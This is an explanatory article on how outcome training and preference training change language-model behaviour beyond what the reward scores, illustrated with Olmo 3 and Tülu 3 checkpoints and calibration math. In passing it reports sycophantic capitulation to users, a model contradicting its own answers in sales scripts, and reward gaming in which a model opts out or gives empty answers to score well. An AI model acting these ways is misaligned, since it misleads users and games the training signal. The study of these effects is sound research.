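# Side Effects of Outcome Training and Preference Training in Language Models, and How to Compare Them

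## What are outcome training and preference training, and what counts as a side effect?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) given the text so far, and writes by drawing tokens according to those probabilities. Developers build one in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't make it an assistant. Given an exam question, it may continue with an answer or with more exam questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

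Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. After that, developers mostly grade answers instead of supplying them to copy. Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better, while outcome training uses a check on the result, such as whether a number matches the correct answer or whether code passes its tests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied SFT, preference training and outcome training, in that order, to Meta's Llama 3.1 models and released a checkpoint (the saved weights) after each stage.

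### One question under outcome training

One school problem is to find how many boxes of 12 pencils a teacher has to buy if she needs 150 pencils. The answer is 13, since 12 boxes hold only 144.

The usual form of outcome training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the pencil question. A program extracts the final number from each, compares it with 13, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Three of the eight match.

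Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is one way to turn the eight marks into changes to the weights. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right answer gets +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. This number is the answer's advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as how much better the answer is than its peers for the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others.

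Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If one of the three right answers contains unnecessary steps, or two mistakes that cancel out, the tokens in those steps or mistakes also get +1.29.

The arithmetic has some other consequences. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing; the developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model family, throw such groups away. And a lone right answer among eight gets +2.65, while a right answer among seven right ones gets only +0.38, so rare successes get a much harder push. (Olmo 3's version leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which softens this.)

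But the choice of an algorithm such as GRPO doesn't determine the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model. For outcome training, Lambert and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward. So a reader can't tell from "trained with GRPO" in a model's documentation which kind of signal the model received.

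### The same question under preference training

Suppose a judge gets two answers to the pencil question. The first reads "13. Twelve boxes hold only 144." The second is warm and neatly laid out, works through the division to get 12.5, and concludes that 12 boxes should be enough. A careful judge picks the first, but a hurried one may well pick the second, and the training data record only which answer was picked.

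In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), those verdicts first go into a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single number. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, used demonstrations on some 13,000 prompts for SFT, fitted a reward model to rankings on 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO against that reward model on another 31,000. The fitting normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

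$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where x is the prompt, r is the reward model's number and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, a lead of 3 means 95%. Once the reward model fits the verdicts, its number takes the place that the 1 or 0 has in RLVR.

Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The update is larger when the model currently ranks the rejected answer higher. DPO doesn't require sampling new answers during training, so the pairs can come from other models.

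The judge can also be a language model. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected answer.

### The objective they share

Under the differences in plumbing, both kinds of training can aim at the same quantity:

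$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The reference model π_ref is normally the checkpoint from which this stage started. The expectation 𝔼 is an average over prompts and over answers sampled from π. The reward r is the checker's score in RLVR and the reward model's score in RLHF; Lambert and colleagues note that the two objectives are otherwise nearly identical. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum with an implicit reward.

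The last term, the KL penalty, uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far π has moved from π_ref. *DemoPSD* (2026) computes the divergence by sampling answers from π, summing the logarithm of the ratio between π's probability and π_ref's over the tokens of each answer, and averaging the sums. The divergence is zero when the models are identical. The weight β sets how heavily this movement is penalized, so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

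Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the outputs from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The first reason is weaker when the reward comes from a checker, because a checker doesn't get less accurate as the model changes, although a sloppy one can still be gamed. The Olmo 3 developers drop the penalty, describe doing so as common practice, and report that training stayed stable. A comparison between a recent RLVR model and a DPO model may therefore also be a comparison between training without a penalty and training with one.

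The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the best π takes each answer's probability under π_ref, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to 1. For the pencil question the starting model is right 37.5% of the time. With a reward of 1 or 0 and β = 1, right answers get 2.7 times their old weight and accuracy goes to 62%. With β = 0.25 they get about 55 times their old weight and accuracy goes to 97%. (Only the ratio r/β matters, so values of β from runs with different reward scales are not comparable. Lambert and colleagues paid 10 for a right answer.)

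In this idealized solution, the right answers keep their proportions to one another. If terse right answers were twice as common as chatty ones before training, they still are afterward. In practice, though, training with a checker also changes things the checker doesn't score. The reason is easiest to see after looking at what the two signals miss.

### What each signal misses

A checker for the pencil question scores only the final number. It doesn't assess the response's reasoning, tone or confidence, or whether the model would drop its answer at the first objection. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a confident wrong answer of 12. Some researchers therefore score the reasoning too. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLVR's gains can look different when measures require a valid chain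 of reasoning as opposed to only a correct answer.

A judge sees the whole answer, which helps, but it also means that tone, layout and persuasiveness can affect the verdict while a mistake slips past. Both human and model judges are known to favour longer answers, which is partly why Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides by answer length. Judges may also prefer answers that agree with them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that if raters systematically favour answers that affirm the user's view, the learned reward can come to favour agreement over correctness. They treat a checker that rewards the wrong thing as having a specification error, which somebody should fix in the program, whereas a reward model with the same fault may be an accurate record of what its raters liked.

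It also matters whose preferences the model is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues stated that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of their labelers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

### What counts as a side effect

A side effect of training is a change in behaviour, good or bad, that the reward did not score. For example, if rewarding a model for correct maths answers also makes it more polite, or less willing to admit ignorance, those changes are side effects. The improvement in maths accuracy is not, because the reward scored it directly.

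In preference training, "score" needs a definition because the judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, and anything in the answer might have influenced it. A workable definition is that the score covers whatever the judges were told to look for. By this definition, honesty was part of the score in Tülu 3's preference stage, since GPT-4o rated it. Flattery is a side effect if it wins votes when nobody asked the judges to favor it, even though the reward model ends up rewarding it.

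Training can change an unscored behaviour if that behaviour is correlated with the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, at the exact solution above, a behaviour becomes more common precisely when it correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. (Their β is 1/β here.) In the pencil example, suppose that 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones contain a hedge such as "I think", and that the starting model hedges 45% of the time. Training at β = 0.25 raises accuracy to 97% and reduces hedging to 21%, even though hedges don't affect the checker's score.

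That is harmless on the pencil question, and arguably good, since the model now has less to hedge about. But the same weights serve every prompt, so a habit of sounding sure, learned on questions the model nearly always gets right, may carry over to questions it mostly gets wrong. The theorem treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum, so it doesn't cover this effect, and whether the habit carries over has to be measured.

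The Tülu 3 results give a rough idea of how large these changes are. Between the preference checkpoint and the final RLVR checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model, grade-school maths (the GSM8K benchmark) rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and instruction-following (IFEval) from 81.1 to 82.4. RLVR rewarded both skills, because about half of its prompts included constraints that a program could verify. Two other measures were not rewarded in that stage: a safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5, and a chat benchmark rose from 33.5 to 34.5. Shifts of a point or two are weak evidence, because these are single scores without error bars and Lambert and colleagues picked the final checkpoint partly for its IFEval result. Their remark that some runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse elsewhere is more informative.

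In a run with only maths prompts, the same gain in instruction-following would have been a side effect. Whether a behaviour counts as a side effect depends on what the run rewarded.

Older terms for side effects imply that they are harmful. Ouyang and colleagues called lower scores on some public benchmarks after RLHF an "alignment tax", but the same training also roughly doubled how often the model gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Tu and colleagues use "RLVR tax" for reduced abstention, miscalibration and drift away from instructions, but say it is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

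The scorecard covers six kinds of behaviour. The table defines each one and gives invented results for two models that both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly.

| Behaviour | What it asks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Does stated confidence match how often the model is right? | States 95% on all 100 answers; 70 are right | States 88% on the 80 it answers; 70 are right |
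| Variety | How much do repeated answers to one prompt differ? | Four methods in eight attempts | One method in eight attempts |
| Deference | Does the model move towards what the user thinks? | Drops 7 of its 70 right answers when the user objects | Drops 28 of 70 |
| Honesty | Does the model say what it otherwise treats as true? | Contradicts its own neutral answer in 6 of 20 sales scripts | In 2 of 20 |
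| Abstention and refusal | When does the model decline to answer? | Never | Says "I don't know" 20 times |
| Instruction-following | Does the answer obey the stated constraints? | Keeps to a one-sentence limit 60 times in 100 | 90 times in 100 |

Which model is better depends on how it will be used. Someone who can test every solution by machine would probably want A, since four methods give more chances of a correct solution than one. B would suit someone who has to act on a single answer they can't check, provided they don't dispute that answer with the model.

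Gaps of this kind occur in real models with matching accuracy. On a factual quiz, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unattempted, while a reasoning model of the same family and size left 76. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.5%, respectively. The reasoning model had learned to reason by imitation, through SFT, and had no outcome training of its own.

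## Which comparisons of checkpoints can show what a training signal does?

The two Qwen models in the factual quiz are from the same family and are the same size, but their training differed in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference made one much more likely to answer. To attribute a side effect to a training signal, researchers need checkpoints that differ in that signal and as little else as possible.

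There are four ways to compare checkpoints. Researchers can look at the successive stages of a released model, train copies of one checkpoint in different ways (a fork), apply outcome training directly to a base model (one that hasn't gone through post-training), or follow the checkpoints saved during a single run. All four need access to intermediate weights, which many developers don't release. Qwen3-32B, for instance, has no public base model.

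### The open families

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, three of the model families that make this work possible. Olmo 3 comes in three lines. Think models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and Tülu 3.

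| Line | SFT | Preference stage | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Answers by people and by models such as GPT-4o | Pairs built from GPT-4o's ratings | Checkers for maths answers and stated constraints |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces, mainly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | 200,000 pairs, each with a large model's answer over a small one's | 105,000 prompts in maths, code, instruction-following and chat |
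| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2.2 million examples without traces, starting from the Think SFT checkpoint | 260,000 pairs from three sources | 172,000 prompts in the same four areas, with easier maths and code |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | None | None | Separate runs for maths, code, instruction-following and chat, and one on a mix |

OLMo 2 has the same sequence of base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. A language model judged its preference pairs, and according to *Olmo 3*, its verifiable rewards came from maths. SmolLM3, a small multilingual model from Hugging Face, has a narrower use as a second example of what preference training does to a model that reasons at length. Most recent open reasoning models skip that stage, and *Olmo 3* names SmolLM3 as an exception.

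### What the stage names hide

Olmo 3's preference stage uses no human preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks the Instruct data into three parts. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. No judge read these pairs, so the label depends only on which model wrote the answer. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations, also written by models.

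The Olmo 3 developers first used GPT-4.1 to judge answers from a pool of mostly strong models, and found no gain over their old OLMo 2 data. They suspect that all the answers were too good, so the pairs had little contrast. They then included answers from weak models in every set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Results about DPO in Olmo 3 are therefore largely about learning to write like strong models and unlike weak ones, and may not hold for models trained on people's votes.

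The final stage also mixes outcome and preference signals. A program scores the maths, code and instruction-following prompts, while a judge model scores general chat answers between 0 and 1. General chat makes up 21,387 of the 104,869 prompts in the Think line (20%) and 49,950 of 171,950 in the Instruct line (29%). For some of these prompts the judge compares the answer with a reference, which is fairly close to checking. For the others it rates quality without one, which is a preference signal. The judge is Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the chosen answers in the large-over-small pairs, so the kinds of answers it favours can influence the trained model twice. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes this stage as using verifiable rewards, which is accurate for roughly 80% of the Think prompts and 71% of the Instruct prompts.

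Even SFT contains some outcome signal. For the Think line, the developers generated up to 16 answers to many of the coding problems and kept those that passed tests. For instruction-following, they likewise kept only answers that met every constraint. Training on these filtered answers teaches a model some of what outcome training would, though the method is still imitation.

### Successive stages of one model

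Many stage-by-stage studies compare released checkpoints, which requires no further training. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, measured the variety of outputs in 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints. Such a comparison can show where in a particular recipe a behaviour appears. That's enough for choosing which checkpoint to deploy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

Outcome training nearly always comes last, so the released checkpoints show what it does to a model that has already had preference training, and almost never what preference training does to a model that has already had outcome training. Some of the gain from outcome training can therefore be a recovery of what preference training lost. Lambert and colleagues report that the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 63.4 on a set of competition maths problems after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after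 RLVR. Of the 7.4 points gained during RLVR, 3.5 only recover what the model lost during DPO. The released checkpoints can't show whether RLVR applied directly to the SFT checkpoint would have reached 67.3 or higher.

A comparison can also miss a signal's effect on a behaviour that an earlier stage has already pushed close to its limit. If SFT has already removed most of the variety from a model's answers, a later stage can reduce it little further, so that stage will look harmless on that measure whatever its signal.

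The data also change along with the method. Karouzos and colleagues found that the final stage slightly raised the variety of meaning in Think and slightly lowered it in Instruct. They reason that the difference probably comes from the state of the model at the start of the stage, since both lines use the same method. They may be right, but the two runs also differed in their prompts, the share that a judge scored, how the developers filtered out easy problems, and the maximum answer length, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

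Finally, developers screen checkpoints before releasing them. The Olmo 3 team ranked candidates by benchmark scores and then tested them in conversation ("vibe tests"), partly to catch bad behaviour that the benchmarks miss. For Instruct, they ran the final training stage from two preference-trained candidates, one with the best scores and one that did better in conversation, and chose among the results. The public checkpoints may therefore have milder side effects than the same training would produce without screening.

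### Forks from one checkpoint

A fork trains two copies of the same weights differently. This removes the problem of order, because the copies' shared history can't explain a difference between them. Any difference can only come from what the experimenter changed and chance.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 DPO models from Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint, using the same prompts but varying which two models wrote the answers. In one comparison, they swapped only the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones. The capitulation rate was 12% in the SFT checkpoint, 35% after training with the original labels, and 0.6% after training with the swapped labels. Both runs used the same optimizer, prompts and answer text, so none of these alone can explain the difference.

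They also used a fork to explain a difference between model families. Capitulation rises in Olmo 3's DPO stage but falls slightly in Tülu 3's. When they retrained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint with Olmo-style pairs, capitulation more than doubled. A study of the released stages alone could have attributed either the rise or the fall to DPO.

Forks can also vary the objective. Olmo 3 trained a development checkpoint to imitate the large model's answers from its preference pairs, which lowered the checkpoint's benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same checkpoint with DPO to prefer those answers over the small model's raised the average to 72.9. The useful signal was therefore in the contrast between the two models' answers.

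The fork that bears most directly on outcome and preference training is also in *Olmo 3*. The developers started from the 7-billion-parameter Think SFT checkpoint and tried DPO alone, 1,000 steps of the final reinforcement learning alone, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning. (They label the reinforcement learning RLVR, though it used the mix that includes judge-scored chat.)

| Measure | SFT | + DPO | + RLVR | + DPO, then RLVR |
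|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| Instruction-following (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |

On instruction-following, the released stages and the fork show similar results. DPO lowers the score slightly, and reinforcement learning raises it by several points from either starting point. On the science questions, reinforcement learning lowers the score by 3.1 points when it follows SFT and raises it by 1.6 when it follows DPO. If that difference is real, the effect of outcome training on this benchmark depends on the training that came before it.

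The 3-point difference may not be real, because each number comes from one evaluation run. The released Think model, trained from the same DPO checkpoint with a nearly identical recipe, averaged 46.2 on the science questions over three runs, while the fork scored 50.2. Some of that 4-point gap may come from differences between the two training runs, but it is still a good reason not to draw conclusions from a 3-point difference.

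The prompts differed as well. Before reinforcement learning, the developers removed problems that the starting checkpoint solved more than 62.5% of the time. The SFT and DPO checkpoints solved different problems, so this filtering left each with a different set, though the developers report that the SFT model did about equally well with either. The DPO data came from another pool of prompts. So the two branches of the fork differ in more than the training signal.

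### Outcome training on a base model

The RL-Zero line skips SFT and preference training, so a side effect that appears there can occur without either. This is useful evidence when people blame RLHF for a behaviour.

But a base model may already have been trained on instruction data and reasoning traces. The Olmo 3 developers deliberately included both in midtraining, the last part of pretraining, to prepare the model for later training. When they applied the same reinforcement learning to two early base models, the one with too little reasoning data in midtraining never began to write longer answers or check its own work. So a habit that seems to come from the reward may already have been in the base model.

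The prompt format can also distort a comparison. A base model hasn't learned the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and it does badly with them. If researchers test both the base model and the trained model with these markers, part of the improvement is just the model getting used to the format. For this reason, the Olmo 3 team used plain prompts for training and removed special formatting from their tests.

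Olmo 3 also reports a control in which the base model was trained on the same problems with random rewards. In work on some other open models, random rewards had raised scores about as much as real ones, possibly because the models had seen the test questions in pretraining and any training brought the answers out. For Olmo 3, random rewards did not improve scores on any benchmark. More studies could use this control, including studies of side effects. If a model becomes overconfident under random rewards too, the cause is the training process and not the information in the reward.

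RL-Zero can't be compared like for like with preference training, because its models start from the base checkpoint, while Olmo 3's DPO models start from an SFT checkpoint that already behaves like an assistant. Measures such as capitulation only make sense for a model that can hold a conversation.

### Checkpoints saved during one run

Checkpoints saved at different steps of a training run show how a side effect grows. It might rise in proportion to the reward, or start only after accuracy has levelled off. In the second case, stopping earlier would avoid it with almost no loss of accuracy.

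The result of a comparison depends on how long the model was trained. The Olmo 3 developers released their 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The score on IFBench, which tests whether models follow unfamiliar constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. A study that labels either model "after RLVR" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) describes the model at only one point in that training.

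Checkpoints from a single run can also show a trade-off. When the same team trained the 7-billion-parameter Think SFT checkpoint only on instruction-following constraints, its scores on a chat benchmark fell as its IFEval scores rose. A run from the same checkpoint on the full mix reached similar IFEval scores without the drop in chat scores. The developers say the judge's reward kept the chat answers well formed. That's plausible, but the full mix also added maths and code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect.

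The measuring tool has to stay valid throughout the run. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied the saved steps of RL-Zero's code run and the OLMo 2 stages using a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the model's internal activations. In post-training, a probe fitted once and reused gave a different trend from one refitted at every checkpoint. Some of the apparent change in the model under the reused probe may therefore come from the probe going out of date.

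Checkpoints from a single training run can show that a behaviour changed while the model trained on a reward, but not whether another reward would have produced the same change. They are most useful when saved from both of two runs that start from the same model and train on different signals.

### The ideal experiment

A clean test would start with one SFT checkpoint and one set of prompts with checkable answers. Experimenters would train several copies of the checkpoint with a checker's reward and several with a reward model fitted to preferences, using the same algorithm for all of them and a different random seed for each.

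The algorithm has to be the same because DPO and RLVR differ in more than the signal. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers that other models wrote, while RLVR learns from the model's own. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that compared reinforcement learning with SFT at equal performance on a new task. Reinforcement learning damaged older skills less, entirely because it used the model's own samples. Their comparison didn't include DPO, but the source of the samples could easily make DPO and RLVR differ in their effects even if both signals favoured identical answers.

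Several seeds are necessary because chance alone can produce gaps as large as the ones being measured. Lambert and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's SFT with different seeds. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model averaged between 59.8 and 60.1, but three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. That 2.6-point spread is about three times the gap between DPO and RLVR in the Olmo 3 fork, though the Olmo 3 model is much smaller.

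The experimenters then have to decide which checkpoints to compare. It makes sense to match them on accuracy, because accuracy affects most of the other measures, as it did with hedging on the pencil question. It also makes sense to match them on KL distance from the starting checkpoint, since a model that has moved further has had more opportunity to change in every respect. But these two criteria usually lead to different choices of checkpoints.

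The same question shows why. If a checker marks answers right or wrong, the smallest KL distance that can take accuracy from p₀ to p is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} = p\,\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

Raising accuracy from 37.5% to 97% requires a KL distance of at least 0.83 from the starting model. Ideal outcome training moves the model exactly that far, because it leaves the right answers in their old proportions. Suppose that half of the right answers were chatty at the start, and that preference training reaches the same 97% but makes all of them chatty. The change in style adds 0.97 × ln 2, or 0.67, for a total of 1.50, so the preference-trained model has moved almost twice as far for the same accuracy. If it had stopped at the same KL distance as the outcome-trained model, its accuracy would be lower, because part of that distance would come from the change in style.

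The right way to match checkpoints depends on the question. Matching on accuracy suits someone choosing between two equally accurate models, who wants to know about all the side effects, including those that arise because one model changed more in training. A researcher who suspects that preference training is no worse than outcome training for the same amount of change needs checkpoints matched on KL distance. It is sensible to save checkpoints throughout both runs and plot each side effect against both accuracy and KL distance.

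The measured KL distance depends on the prompts, and longer answers contribute more tokens to the sum, so a study should report its prompts and answer lengths too. Researchers can also set a target distance in advance. Lambert describes how the first RLHF work on language models used a controller that adjusted the penalty weight β during training. The controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the KL distance was above its target, and lowered it by up to 2% when the distance was below. Runs with different seeds ended up at about the same distance.

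Many current RLVR recipes have no KL penalty to adjust, and counting training steps is a poor substitute. Lambert shows a run of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter base model without a KL penalty (β = 0), in which the KL distance climbed and then fluctuated over about a million sampled answers.

Each existing study meets some of the requirements for this comparison. The Olmo 3 fork starts both arms from one SFT checkpoint, and their averages happen to be nearly equal (72.7 and 71.9), but the arms use different prompts and algorithms, and each was run only once. Blank and colleagues vary the preference data and hold almost everything else fixed, but have no outcome-trained arm. The random-reward control comes closest in form. It compares two rewards using the same starting weights, prompts and algorithm, though one of the rewards is noise. Wen and colleagues trained with two meaningful rewards,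 but their experiment bears mainly on honesty.

Nobody seems to have run a comparison on these families that combines all of these elements, and training time is probably part of the reason. The final stage of the 7-billion-parameter Think model took the developers about 15 days at first, and six once they had rebuilt their software. Even at six days each, the ten runs needed to compare two rewards with five seeds each would take 60 days on the same hardware.

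## Does either signal make a model's confidence less reliable?

When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Post-training has had a reputation for harming calibration since 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared two checkpoints on multiple-choice exam questions. The pretrained model's probabilities for the answer options differed from how often those options were right by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, which included RLHF, the average gap grew about tenfold, to 7.4 points. OpenAI published results for only these two checkpoints, so the harm could have come from imitating examples, from the preference signal or from both.

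Later studies report anything from severe damage to clear improvement, and a good part of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure.

### Three measures of confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It is 90% confident in five of its answers, four of which are right, and 60% confident in the other five, two of which are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 0.1 (90% confidence, 80% accuracy) and 0.2 (60% confidence, 40% accuracy). The groups are equally large, so the ECE is 0.15.

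The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. At 60%, the scores are 0.36 and 0.16. The ten answers average 0.225.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

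A low ECE and Brier score are good, and so is a high AUROC. The same ten answers with other confidence levels give quite different results:

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (four right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 20% on the six right, 10% on the four wrong | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

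A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The model in the last row reports confidence that is far too low, but anyone with a sample of marked answers could learn to read 20% as "right" and 10% as "wrong". So a bad ECE can often be fixed after training if the AUROC is good, but relabelling can't help if a model reports the same confidence for every answer.

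The second row can also be used as a test, because if a model is certain of every answer, its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer, or they can ask it to state its confidence as a number. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses a hybrid method for open-ended answers. It asks the model "Is this answer correct?" and divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

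These readings can differ a lot within one model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied outcome training to the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, while the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Both were badly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.37 and 0.36. Damani and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities are inflated because the model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so it is only copying when it writes the final answer. After training on maths problems instead, the AUROCs were 0.47 and 0.52, so neither reading was much use.

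For RLHF models, however, stated confidence may be better calibrated than token probabilities. Damani and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tian and colleagues that found this. A calibration result for one measure therefore doesn't establish the same result for the other.

### What a reward teaches about confidence

Suppose a model's answer is right with probability p, and the model states a confidence of q. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is p, whether the model claims 100%, 60% or 5% confidence. The reward therefore doesn't directly encourage the model to report its confidence truthfully or to exaggerate it. The stated confidence can still drift if it happens to correlate with reward, as hedging did on the pencil question. In ordinary outcome training, though, the model usually doesn't have to state a number.

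Damani and colleagues make the number count by subtracting a Brier term from the reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

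$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the model does best to report the true probability. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 20%, reporting those probabilities earns 0.49 and 0.04 on average. Deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence earns 0.

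The second property is easy to lose. The logarithmic score is another standard measure that rewards honest confidence, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0. An honest attempt earns more than 0 on average only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model had to predict random draws and could opt out with an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score opted out nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy, while the Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy. On HotpotQA, where the chances of being right were better, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. A model trained with the Brier term alone learned to give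 empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

Token probabilities are different because training acts on them directly. Suppose a model judges whether each of its answers is correct by writing "Yes" or "No", and 60% of the answers are right but the model can't tell which. If it writes "Yes" with probability w, a reward for correct judgements averages 0.6w + 0.4(1 − w). This is highest at w = 1, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty even though only 60% of the answers are right. SFT on the same correct labels minimizes −0.6 ln w − 0.4 ln(1 − w), which is lowest at w = 0.6. Adding a KL penalty to the reward reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. For a model that starts at w = 0.6, the optimum is 0.77 with a penalty weight of β = 0.25 and 0.99 with β = 0.05.

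Xie and colleagues make this argument in general terms: SFT fits the frequencies in the data, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever gets more reward. They extend the argument to DPO, which fits the probability that one answer beats another, not the probability of giving either one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Alignment Paradox* that on a pair with a fixed label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. However, the pressure to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows, and training ends at some point. The gap can also widen because the rejected answer becomes less likely, which needn't make the model certain of the chosen one.

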